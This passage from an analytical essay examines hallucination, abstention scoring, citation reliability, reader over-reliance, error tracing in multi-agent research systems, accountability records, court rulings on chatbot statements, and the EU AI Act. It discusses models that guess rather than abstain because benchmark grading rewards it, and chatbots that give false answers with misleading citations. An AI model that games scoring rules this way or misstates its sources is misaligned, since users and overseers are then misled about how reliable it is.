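| 0.7 | 2.33 | −3.3 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 4 | −55 | −15 | 0 |

As the penalty rises, the best policy changes from answering everything to answering only the first group, and then to answering nothing. At a threshold of 0.8, the system's overconfidence would lead it to answer the first group, which it rates at 90 per cent, and lose 15 points. Abstaining would give it a score of zero.

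The arithmetic is sound, but it describes a model that maximises its test score. How much of real models' guessing comes from grading has to be measured. Kalai and colleagues trace many errors to an earlier stage of training. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model that has completed only that stage to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. They also concede that their scheme penalises trivial and dangerous errors equally. Ideally, the penalty would reflect the harm a mistake could do, but they consider this impractical because the harm varies with the use and the user.

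Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, have since published a version of the argument in *Nature*.

### Accuracy and abstention in 2026

AA-Omniscience is a 6,000-question test of factual recall run by Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models. Its index adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for abstaining, with the final score scaled to between −100 and 100. Under this rule, answering raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being correct is above a threshold of 0.5.

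The best score on the index rose from 33 in April 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) to 44 in September (GPT-6 Astra) and 54 by early October (Gemini 4 Carbon). The index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so a model's index and accuracy can be used to work out how often it abstained. The last two columns of the table are calculated this way. Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy isn't among the three highest, so it can't be much above 66 per cent, which limits what its other figures can be.

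| Model | Index | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | 20 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (October) | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (October) | 54 | 66% or less | 12% or less | 22% or more |

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model in April, but Artificial Analysis ranked it only third on the index because it rarely abstained. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon scored higher on the index. Gemini 4 Carbon was right at least 85 per cent of the time when it answered, compared with about 76 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1.

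A stricter penalty would widen that gap. If the answers stayed the same and each error lost 3 points, Claude Fable 5.1 would score 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon at least 30. GPT-5.5 would score −54, far worse than a program that always replied "I don't know". Before anyone can call a system trustworthy, they have to name the contract, including the right penalty for errors. A threshold of 0.5 is surely too low for a drug dose.

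Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. GPT-5.5's rate is therefore 37/43, or 86 per cent, although only 37 per cent of all its responses were wrong. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1 per cent. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

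The choice of denominator can even move a model from worst to best in a ranking. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models invent software package names when writing code. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of inventions as a share of all packages mentioned (5.02 per cent) but the lowest as a share of all responses (2.15 per cent). The second rate was the lowest mainly because the model refused 31.5 per cent of the requests. Leaving out the refusals would raise that rate to about 3.1 per cent.

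### Combining accuracy, citation and abstention

Some researchers combine these qualities in a single score. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG*, introduced Trust-Score for models that answer from retrieved documents:

Trust-Score = (F1_refusal + F1_correctness + F1_citation) / 3

The first part measures whether the model answers when the documents contain at least some of the answer and refuses when they don't. The second measures how many of the expected facts the model gives, counting only facts that the documents contain. The third is citation F1, which combines citation recall and precision.

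Because the score is a plain average, a model can make up for a loss on one part with an equal gain on another. Two Llama models that Song and colleagues had trained with their own method got almost the same total on ExpertQA, a set of questions from specialists:

| Model | Questions answered | Refusal | Correctness | Citation | Trust-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 15.4% | 64.9 | 20.3 | 62.1 | 49.1 |
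| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 7.2% | 56.9 | 11.7 | 78.4 | 49.0 |

The smaller model answered twice as many questions and did much better on correctness, while the larger one did better on citation. A help desk and a law firm might well want different models, but the totals give no reason to prefer either.

A total score can also hide changes during development. On ELI5, a second stage of training barely moved the total for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, from 44.83 to 44.87. But the citation score rose by 3.4 points, the correctness and refusal scores got slightly worse, and the model answered a third fewer questions (15.5 per cent, down from 23.6).

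Song and colleagues publish the component scores along with the total, so readers can spot these exchanges. But even the component scores can miss a falsehood that a source supports. The correctness score counts how many expected facts an answer contains and doesn't penalize additional claims. An answer could give every expected fact about *Guts*, add the wrong release date with a citation to the page that has it wrong, and still get full marks.

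## Do citations help readers rely on the right answers?

Citations and confidence scores are supposed to help readers decide which answers to believe. Researchers often test this by asking people how much they trust the answers, but reported trust is not evidence that the answers are trustworthy. An increase in trust is an improvement only if right answers gain more trust than wrong ones.

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. To measure them, experimenters have to know which answers are right and count how many right and how many wrong answers readers accept. In the following invented case, a reader gets 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, first without citations and then with them.

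| | Without citations | With citations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 76 of 80 (95%) | 78 of 80 (97.5%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 16 of 20 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Difference between the two rates | 15 points | 7.5 points |
| All answers accepted | 92 | 96 |
| Correct decisions | 76 + 4 = 80 | 78 + 2 = 80 |

With citations, the reader trusts the system more but is worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. This doesn't show in the number of correct decisions, because the reader accepts two more right answers but also two more wrong ones. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would also make 80 correct decisions. If accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, the citations have left this reader worse off.

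Asking people to rate trustworthiness instead of trust probably wouldn't help. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK the output of an AI system that classifies skin lesions. For each of 15 cases, participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The three ratings were almost interchangeable, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. The ratings also showed no sign of matching the system's performance better with experience, which is unsurprising because participants didn't learn which predictions were right.

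### Random citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Some participants got relevant citations, which were pages returned by a Google search for the answer's text, while others got random citations taken from earlier participants' questions.

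Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and five citations had no clear advantage over one. According to the paper's abstract, trust rose even when the citations were random. Participants saw only bracketed numbers and had to move the mouse over one to see its web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10 per cent, so for the rest they could not tell a random citation from a relevant one.

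Overall, participants still trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. The gap presumably came from chance differences between the groups or from the participants who looked at the citations, as 83 of 197 did at least once. Seeing an irrelevant address could also have lowered their trust in later answers. Random citations seem to have raised trust only when participants didn't look at them. When participants had looked at one, their average trust was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citation, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

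Ding and colleagues probably overstate the certainty of their comparison of zero, one and five citations, because they treat about 3,000 ratings from only 303 people as independent. More importantly, they measured trust without scoring the answers as right or wrong, so their results can't show whether citations widened or narrowed the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

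### Does checking lower trust?

Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. Ding and colleagues take this to support a theory that trusting someone means not monitoring them, so people check when they already have doubts. But checking could also have caused the doubts. For example, a participant who asked about the Moon might have found that the citation had nothing to do with it. A strange or badly written answer could also have both lowered trust and prompted people to check.

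The experiment can't separate these explanations, because participants chose when to check. The researchers could have asked for a rating before and after each check to see whether the rating changed. They could also have prompted a random half of the participants to check. Comparing relevant with random citations would help too, because if checking lowers trust through what people find, it should lower trust much more when the citation is random.

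The measure of checking was also weak, because the researchers counted a check whenever someone moved the mouse over a citation, which displayed an address but not the page itself. Participants with five citations checked more often, perhaps partly because they had more citations to pass over by accident.

### How often do readers look?

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) recorded how 12 undergraduates used the references in nine systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. ChatGPT had the highest hovering and clicking rates, at only about 22 and 12 per cent. Even so, average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, including for some systems whose references the researchers had judged poor.

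The students were told to evaluate the accuracy of each answer, so they may have checked more than people do in ordinary use. But they had no personal stake in questions such as why leaves change colour in autumn, and some may already have known the answers. Twelve students are too few for a reliable estimate, and Ouyang and Narechania call the study preliminary. Satisfaction also differs from reliance, since someone can like an answer without acting on it.

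### When sources help

The best evidence that citations can help readers discriminate between right and wrong answers comes from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional model, and varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with clickable sources. "Explanation" means supporting details for the answer, not an account of how the model reached it.

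Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources also made people more likely to accept right answers, though by a smaller amount, but made them less likely to accept wrong ones.

Both explanations and sources made participants more confident in their own answers and more satisfied with the justification. A company that tested the two features only by asking users to rate them would have missed this contrast and concluded that both worked.

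People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. This result is weaker, because only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers had contradictions, and those contradictions had arisen naturally instead of being assigned at random.

The form of the evidence also affects how well readers judge answers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, a 2026 user study, people checked AI-generated answers using a full document, a few passages retrieved from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. They did about as well with the passages as with the full document, and were faster. They also decided quickly with the explanations, but relied on them too much and were less accurate. Readers can compare a passage with the answer themselves, whereas an explanation is another model's judgment, which may also be wrong.

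### When a source seems to support a wrong answer

Most of the experiments so far let participants choose whether to look at a source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, required participants to check. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions, then saw the answer and cited passages from a retrieval system called CORA. They had to judge whether each passage supported CORA's answer before they could keep or change their own. The physicians were right 70.8 per cent of the time at first and 82.6 per cent after seeing CORA's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

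To measure reliance, Chanda and colleagues use two rates that leave out the cases in which the physician and CORA agreed from the start:

- relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the physician changed to CORA's answer, out of those where the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right;
- relative self-reliance is the share in which the physician kept the right answer, out of those where the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong.

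Ideally both rates would be 100 per cent. They are more informative than the acceptance rate, since a physician who accepts an answer that matches their own may not be relying on CORA. Overall they were 64.3 and 64.6 per cent, but they depended heavily on what the physician thought of the citations.

| Physician's judgement of the passages | Took CORA's right answer | Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong |
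|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None does | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. These numbers are small, and the experimenters didn't control which passages seemed supportive. A physician who was already unsure might have been more likely both to see support in the passage and to change their answer. Physicians also never saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study can't show whether the citations did more good than harm.

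Contrary to what Chanda and colleagues argue, a source can truly support a wrong answer, because the source itself can be out of date. Some of the physicians may therefore have judged the passage correctly and still been misled. Getting people to read the sources would not have prevented those errors.

The results don't necessarily conflict with those of Kim and colleagues. Sources that expose errors can make readers accept fewer wrong answers on average, even if sources that appear to confirm errors still do harm. The overall effect depends on how common each kind is.

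The gain in accuracy also needs careful interpretation. The paper's counts imply that CORA was right in about 87 per cent of these cases, so the physicians would have scored higher than their 82.6 per cent if they had copied every answer. But they would then have caught none of CORA's errors, giving them a self-reliance rate of zero. Whether copying would be better medical practice depends on how harmful those errors are, which the accuracy figure doesn't reflect.

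### Displays of uncertainty

A display could instead show readers which answers are likely to be wrong. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people and eight hard medical questions, four of which the model had answered incorrectly. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step in the argument, or shading on individual words. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

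| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points | 61.7% |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading individual words raised acceptance of right and wrong answers by nearly the same amount, so people agreed with the model more but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Showing a score for the whole answer seems to have made them worse at this, but that could be due to chance. The scores themselves may be part of the problem, since models are often overconfident.

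*PaperTrail* (2026) summarises several earlier experiments with more encouraging results, in which uncertainty cues reduced over-reliance. In one, marking uncertain words reduced over-reliance, but people often took longer and appropriate reliance did not reliably improve. People who reject more answers of every kind also accept fewer wrong ones, so a fall in acceptance of wrong answers is not enough to show that a display works.

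People also checked less when they saw scores for each step. The estimated chance that someone would click a link fell from 55.7 to 31.8 per cent, and the chance of a web search fell from 34.2 to 24.7 per cent. Villavicencio and colleagues worry that showing these scores discourages independent checking. However, these participants ran a web search for 33.9 per cent of wrong answers but only 15.7 per cent of right ones, so they seem to have mainly skipped searches they didn't need. Their final answers were no more accurate, perhaps because the questions were hard even for people who searched.

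### Displays of provenance

Showing readers what supports a claim has produced much larger effects, but in experiments that made the task easier. In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 81 people rated short texts about silk, matcha and quantum computing from 0 (fabricated) to 10 (factual). Some texts were true and others were fluent but made up. With no label, the false texts scored slightly higher than the true ones (6.28 against 5.78). With a "Made with AI" label, the true texts scored 1.66 points higher than the false ones. With a panel showing how many claims had been verified and from which sources, the gap was 4.15 points.

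The panel always showed a high score for true texts and a score near zero for false ones, so participants only had to believe it. The experiment shows that people will follow a clear and accurate signal, but nobody in the study saw an inaccurate one, and they might follow that just as readily. When Zhang and colleagues tested their actual scoring method on 200 answers, it scored 0.535 at separating true answers from false ones, where 0.5 is chance. The comparison between displays was also uneven, because the false text with the panel was always about matcha. The 4.15 points are best read as an upper limit on what the panel could achieve.

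In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) studied claims about data, such as the percentage of shoppers who abandon their carts. Their citations show the steps used to calculate a number. In the first of two experiments, each with 90 people, every claim was correct. Participants rated the claims' accuracy from −3 to 3, and the average ratings were 2.55 with citations, 2.44 with computer code and 0.93 with no explanation.

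Code was almost as convincing as the citations, although 17 of the 30 people who saw it had little or no programming experience. They may have found the number in the code's output, which was also on the screen, or been reassured just by seeing code. An experiment with only correct claims can't distinguish these possibilities, because any increase in belief looks like an improvement.

In the second experiment, four of the ten claims were wrong, and participants rated these as less accurate when they saw citations than when they saw code or no explanation. Together, the two experiments suggest that citations help readers tell correct claims from wrong ones. However, the citations marked the wrong claims and the conflicting steps in red, so the system had found the errors for the reader. A version with the same steps but no red marking would show whether people can find errors themselves.

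### Sensible selectivity or neglect?

Low rates of checking don't prove that readers are careless. Checking takes time, and it makes sense to spend that time on claims where a mistake would matter. If p is the chance that a claim is wrong, L is the loss that a check would prevent in that case, and c is the cost of checking, then a reader should check when:

p × L > c

If a claim has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong and the mistake would waste ten minutes, checking it saves half a minute on average. A check that takes one minute therefore isn't worth doing. For a drug dose, the loss from a mistake is so large that even a small chance of error justifies opening the source.

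An overall click rate can't show whether readers follow this rule. Imagine two readers who each see 100 claims, of which ten are important, and who each check ten of them:

| | Important claims checked | Other claims checked | Overall rate | Important errors left unchecked, if a fifth of claims are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective reader | 9 of 10 | 1 of 90 | 10% | 0.2 on average |
| Neglectful reader | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 10% | 1.8 on average |

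Both kinds of reader would fit the rate of about 10 per cent that Ding and colleagues found. To tell them apart, researchers would need to record, for each claim, how serious an error would be, whether the reader already knew the answer, whether the claim was right, whether the source would have exposed a mistake, whether the reader opened the source, and whether they then accepted the claim. Ideally, researchers would also vary the stakes at random, for example by paying a large bonus for some randomly chosen questions and a small one for the rest. Selective readers should check more when the bonus is large and accept fewer wrong answers as a result. If neither changes, neglect is the better explanation.

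None of these studies has all of that data. The closest finding is that people who saw uncertainty scores for each step searched more often when the answer was wrong, which suggests some sensitivity to p. It doesn't show whether they were sensitive to L, because the stakes didn't vary. Readers may also find p hard to judge from the answer alone, since an unsupported claim usually has a working link to a relevant page.

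Low stakes are a less convincing reason not to check answers in scholarly work. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 63 people who had briefly tried a system for writing systematic literature reviews that requires a researcher to approve its output at several points. Of these, 22 (34.9 per cent) said they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking. The survey did not measure whether they checked anything when the system asked for their approval.

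## Who answers for a wrong answer, and what record does that require?

When readers don't check a citation, a wrong answer stands until somebody else finds the error. In 2023 Huang and Chang argued that citations would also make it easier to hold someone responsible. They compared language models with search engines, which also pass on false and private material but link every result to its page. In their view, a model that gives no source gives no credit for valuable information and makes it hard to tell who should answer for harmful information.

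They illustrate the second problem with the sentence "Women are better suited for caregiving roles than men". Without a citation, this may be taken for the model's own opinion. If the model begins the sentence with "According to [1]", readers can see where the bias came from.

The argument works fairly well for the author of page 1. If the page contains the claim, critics can ask its author to defend it. But the citation doesn't identify anyone at the company whose system chose the page and repeated the claim, or make anyone there explain that choice or face consequences for it. If the page doesn't contain the claim, the citation directs blame at an author who never made it.

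A citation can also move the work of checking an answer from the company to the reader. This doesn't help people whom the answer describes falsely, since they may never see the answer or its links.

### The record behind an answer

Suppose a hospital's question-answering system recommends 40 mg of a drug for a patient with kidney disease and links to a guideline. A week later, a pharmacist notices that the guideline says 20 mg. An investigator who has only the answer and the link can't tell whether the system misread the guideline or the guideline has changed since. The table shows what a fuller record of this invented case might contain.

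| Item | What the record contains | What the investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A request for the adult dose with kidney disease | The user mentioned the condition |
| Searches | The drug's name, "adult dose", "kidney disease" | The system looked for the right thing |
| Page as it stood | 40 mg for most adults, 20 mg with kidney disease | The guideline was already correct |
| Intermediate output | A note: "Kidney disease: 40 mg [1]" | The model that summarised the page took the wrong figure |
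| Final answer | "40 mg", citing the guideline | The model that wrote the answer copied the note |
| Instructions | "Summarise each page in one line" | The limit may have encouraged the mistake |
| Model version and settings | The exact version, and how much randomness it used | The investigator can repeat the run |

The investigator can now rerun the summary many times, with and without the one-line limit. If the mistake is much rarer without the limit, the limit is a likely cause, and whoever set it should explain why. Without the note, the model that wrote the final answer would have looked responsible.

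*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 122 studies of accountability in applications of language models. It describes a similar record, covering each output's model version, prompt, retrieved documents, configuration and uncertainty. It calls the practice "emerging" and finds no standard format for it. The list leaves out intermediate outputs, which the investigator needed in the dose case. This may be because the framework assumes a single output that a person reviews before acting on it. The paper acknowledges that this assumption fails for agents, which can act before anyone can review what they are doing.

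Companies already publish model cards, which describe a model at its release, but these are a poor substitute for a log of how the system produced an answer. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that model cards record what the developers intended, while the system in use may since have received new instructions or documents. A log has limits too, because it doesn't show whether the answer is right.

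### Which component made the mistake?

Many deep research systems consist of several agents, each of them a language model with its own job. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, trace errors through such systems by comparing each agent's output with the material that agent received. A model judge, GPT-5 mini, takes a faulty sentence from the final report and tests the agent that wrote it:

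1. It collects every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If these don't fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
2. It removes the passages that had no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
3. It looks for citations on the sentence itself. If there are none, the error is an uncited output.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear on the sentence. If these no longer support it, the citations are insufficient.

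If the agent passes every test, the judge moves back to the agent that wrote the supporting passage and repeats the procedure. It stops when it finds an error or reaches a source page. In the dose case, the final answer would pass because it matches the note, but the note would fail because it doesn't match the guideline.

Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to three open-source systems on 20 questions from DeepResearch Bench.

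| System | Citation recall | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors that are hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q (Nvidia) | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

In AI-Q, the researcher agent made mistakes in 70.8 per cent of the sentences sampled from its notes, while the orchestrator made mistakes in 30.9 per cent of its own. Yet the method traced 14.8 per cent of the final report's errors to the researcher agent, partly because many of its notes never reach the report.

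The order of the search probably also affects the result, because the method starts at the end and stops at the first fault it finds. If a researcher invents a statistic and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator and never checks the researcher. The 84.7 per cent is therefore the share of errors for which the orchestrator was the last agent at fault, and the same sentences may contain earlier mistakes that the method did not count.

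Some of the blame also depends on a rule about what each agent should do. Hirsch and colleagues fault an orchestrator that repeats an uncited note because they require agents to avoid uncited material. One could equally fault the researcher for leaving out the citation.

Annotators classified 50 sentences from AI-Q to check the method's accuracy. The method's labels matched theirs for 76 per cent of the sentences, and its locations for the supporting passages matched theirs in 75 per cent of the relevant cases. With only 50 sentences, the true figure for labels could plausibly be between about 63 and 86 per cent. Errors can also accumulate as the method works backwards. If each step were right 76 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a trace through two agents would be entirely right only 58 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough to show developers where to look first,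 but it is weak evidence for blaming a particular supplier for a sentence.

The diagnosis suggested some simple repairs. Telling AI-Q's orchestrator not to use uncited information raised citation recall from 64.5 to 69.6 per cent on 50 questions, and giving the orchestrator extracts from the pages instead of the researcher's notes raised recall to 69.7 per cent. These gains are about as large as the uncertainty in the averages, so they could be due to chance.

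When different companies supply the parts of a system, locating an error could help identify which company should answer for it. AI-Q, for example, uses a frontier model as its orchestrator and a small open model as its researcher. However, the method for locating errors needs the system's internal log, which Hirsch and colleagues also used to see the pages as the agents had read them. Outsiders usually don't have this log for a commercial research agent.

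### Privacy and cost

A full record of people's questions would reveal a lot about their health, money and legal troubles. Chaturvedi and colleagues list the conflict between traceability and privacy as one of five tensions that no existing rule or standard resolves. Huang and Chang warn that even citations, the visible part of the record, carry some risk, because someone could use extensive citations to gather sensitive information.

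Storage is probably a smaller obstacle. If an answer draws on 50 pages with 20 kilobytes of text each, storing those pages takes one megabyte. A service that gives a million such answers a day would need about 180 terabytes to keep six months of records, and less if it stored each identical page only once. Controlling who can read the records and using them to investigate complaints would probably cost more.

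A reasonable compromise would be to delete most records after a fixed period but preserve any that someone has complained about. Users could also receive a copy, so that the company doesn't hold the only evidence. This wouldn't help people who learn of a false statement only after the deletion date. A longer period would help them, but the company would also keep everyone else's questions for longer.

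### What courts have decided

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the record of an airline chatbot's answer was a customer's screenshot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers after their grandmother died in November 2022. According to its answer, customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel.

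The chatbot's link worked and led to a relevant page, but the page did not support the answer, as with many citations in the audits. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct information on its website. The tribunal replied that the airline hadn't explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another.

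The airline also denied liability for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal read this as claiming, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and rejected the claim because the chatbot was part of the website. The essay *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) uses the case to argue that liability is one of the public's most important means of demanding accuracy.

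Moffatt won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an inaccurate or misleading statement, negligence, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. The tribunal found all five even though Air Canada gave it no information about how the chatbot worked. A company can therefore be held liable for a chatbot's statement without anyone explaining how the chatbot produced it. Missing evidence counted against the airline, which relied on contract terms without producing them and offered no figures of its own for the reduced fare. The tribunal ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

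OpenAI won the defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI* in a Georgia court on 19 May 2025. A journalist named Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. According to the ABA Journal, Riehl found out within about an hour and a half that this was untrue, and he never published it.

*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's reasons. The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, partly because OpenAI repeatedly warned users about errors. An AEI article recounts that ChatGPT had also responded that it couldn't open the link to the lawsuit Riehl gave it. The court also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, and Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss.

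The court's reasoning on negligence matters most for record-keeping. The court rejected the argument that releasing a system known to make mistakes is negligent in itself. Walters needed to show what a careful publisher would have done and how OpenAI had fallen short, but he offered evidence of neither. He also didn't challenge the testimony of OpenAI's expert about the company's efforts to reduce errors. A claimant who can't see a company's records will often struggle to show a specific failure.

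The two cases don't conflict, because they involved different kinds of harm. Moffatt believed the answer and lost money, while Riehl doubted it and checked. In *Defamation in the AI Era*, the law firm Quinn Emanuel considers the grounds of the Walters decision narrow and notes that harder cases are pending, including some about users who didn't know chatbots invent things and companies that ignored repeated warnings.

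In May 2026 a regional court in Munich went further than the Georgia court and treated Google's AI Overviews as Google's own statements. For some searches, the overviews had linked two publishers to scams. The judgment, LG München I (2026), lists the claims that Google may not repeat, including that one publisher lures customers into "subscription traps" and demands payment from people who have already paid. It also reproduces the overview as it appeared, so here too a saved image recorded the system's output.

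PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) gives the court's reasons: the overviews use their own wording, they contained claims that appeared in no source, and treating them like search results would leave victims without a remedy. Google faces fines of up to 250,000 euros per violation. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court also rejected Google's argument that users should check the results themselves.

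The links in the overview were useful to the court, though they didn't protect Google. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious companies that the overview mentioned, which helped to show that Google's system had made the connection. This supports a modest version of Huang and Chang's argument. Citations can help establish whether a false claim came from a page or from the system, provided an institution has the power to act on the result.

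The ruling may not last. It is an interim injunction (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*), and the court denied part of the publishers' request (translation published by PPC Land, 2026). Google told Reuters that it would appeal because the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" (Foo, 2026, *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules*). In early June, a Berlin court reached the opposite conclusion in a different context, according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* (2026). It treated the overviews as another form of search result, for which Google bears only limited liability.

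### When a firm's name is on the report

An organisation that publishes machine-written errors under its own name is easier to identify than the party behind a chatbot's answer. In June 2026, Hale reported in *A major KPMG report on AI* that a publication by the professional services firm KPMG was full of AI hallucinations. Hale also reported that GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, was warning of a rise in invented citations.

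Press coverage can damage a firm's reputation, but it doesn't oblige the firm to explain itself. To give a full account, KPMG would have to say how the errors got past its reviewers, correct the report and tell the people who relied on it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The duties in the EU AI Act depend on what a system is for. Few of them require the kind of record the hospital's investigator needed, and the strictest duties apply only to systems with "high-risk" uses. These include certain systems for hiring and lending, and systems that help courts research facts and law. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because someone asks it a medical question.

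| Duty | What it covers | What it requires | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency (Article 50) | Systems that interact directly with people | Telling people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Rules for general-purpose models (Chapter V) | The models underneath many answering systems | Documentation and copyright duties, plus testing and incident reports for models with systemic risk | August 2025 |
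| Documentation and logging (Articles 11 and 12) | High-risk systems | Technical documentation and automatic logs of events | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

Chaturvedi and colleagues give August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 has since postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

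Article 50 also requires providers to label generated text with a machine-detectable mark. The mark identifies the text as machine-generated but doesn't show where its content came from. For high-risk systems, companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months. The Act doesn't explicitly require logs to include copies of web pages or notes passed between models, so a company could comply and still be unable to explain the wrong dose.

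The Act does provide a forum and consequences. Providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to the authorities, and breaches can bring fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. But a fine doesn't compensate the person who received the wrong answer, who may have to go to court as Moffatt did.

### Measuring correction and redress

Four measures would show how well a company deals with wrong answers:

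- **Traceable errors:** the share of confirmed errors for which the record shows where the mistake entered. Errors with missing records should count as untraceable.
- **Time to correction:** the time from the first report until the system stops making the claim, including when people reword the question.
- **Notice:** the share of people who received the wrong answer whom the company told about it.
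- **Redress:** the share of people reporting harm who got a decision from someone able to correct the answer or pay compensation, and how long they waited.

Moffatt first applied for a refund 83 days before the airline admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading. The admission came three days after Moffatt sent the screenshot. The airline said it had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The order to pay came almost 15 months after the first application. The ruling doesn't mention whether the airline told other customers who might have received the same answer.

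A company could do well on the first measure by confirming very few errors, so an outside body would also need to check a random sample of answers for unreported mistakes. Notice is the hardest measure to improve without harming privacy, because a company can warn people about an old answer only if it still knows who received it.

Hirsch and colleagues come closest to the first measure, but they traced errors in open-source systems they ran themselves. In their review, Chaturvedi and colleagues found no shared measures of accountability, and found that enforcement and redress were its least studied parts. They propose some indicators, including the share of incidents an organisation has closed, but an organisation could close an incident without correcting the answer.

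No major operator appears to publish any of the four measures for its question-answering system. In response to the Munich ruling, Google said that the "overwhelming majority" of AI Overviews were accurate and that it acts swiftly when they violate its policies. It gave no error rate or correction time.

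## What do current benchmarks leave unmeasured?

Operators publish little about their own errors, so anyone comparing question-answering systems has to rely mostly on benchmarks. The table covers eight benchmarks and scores, two of which need a full description. *EXPERTQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) had specialists judge answers to their own questions. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked models to mark the exact place in a document that supports an answer.

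| Benchmark | Support | Causal use | Truth | Source quality | Calibration | Reader reliance | Traceability of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
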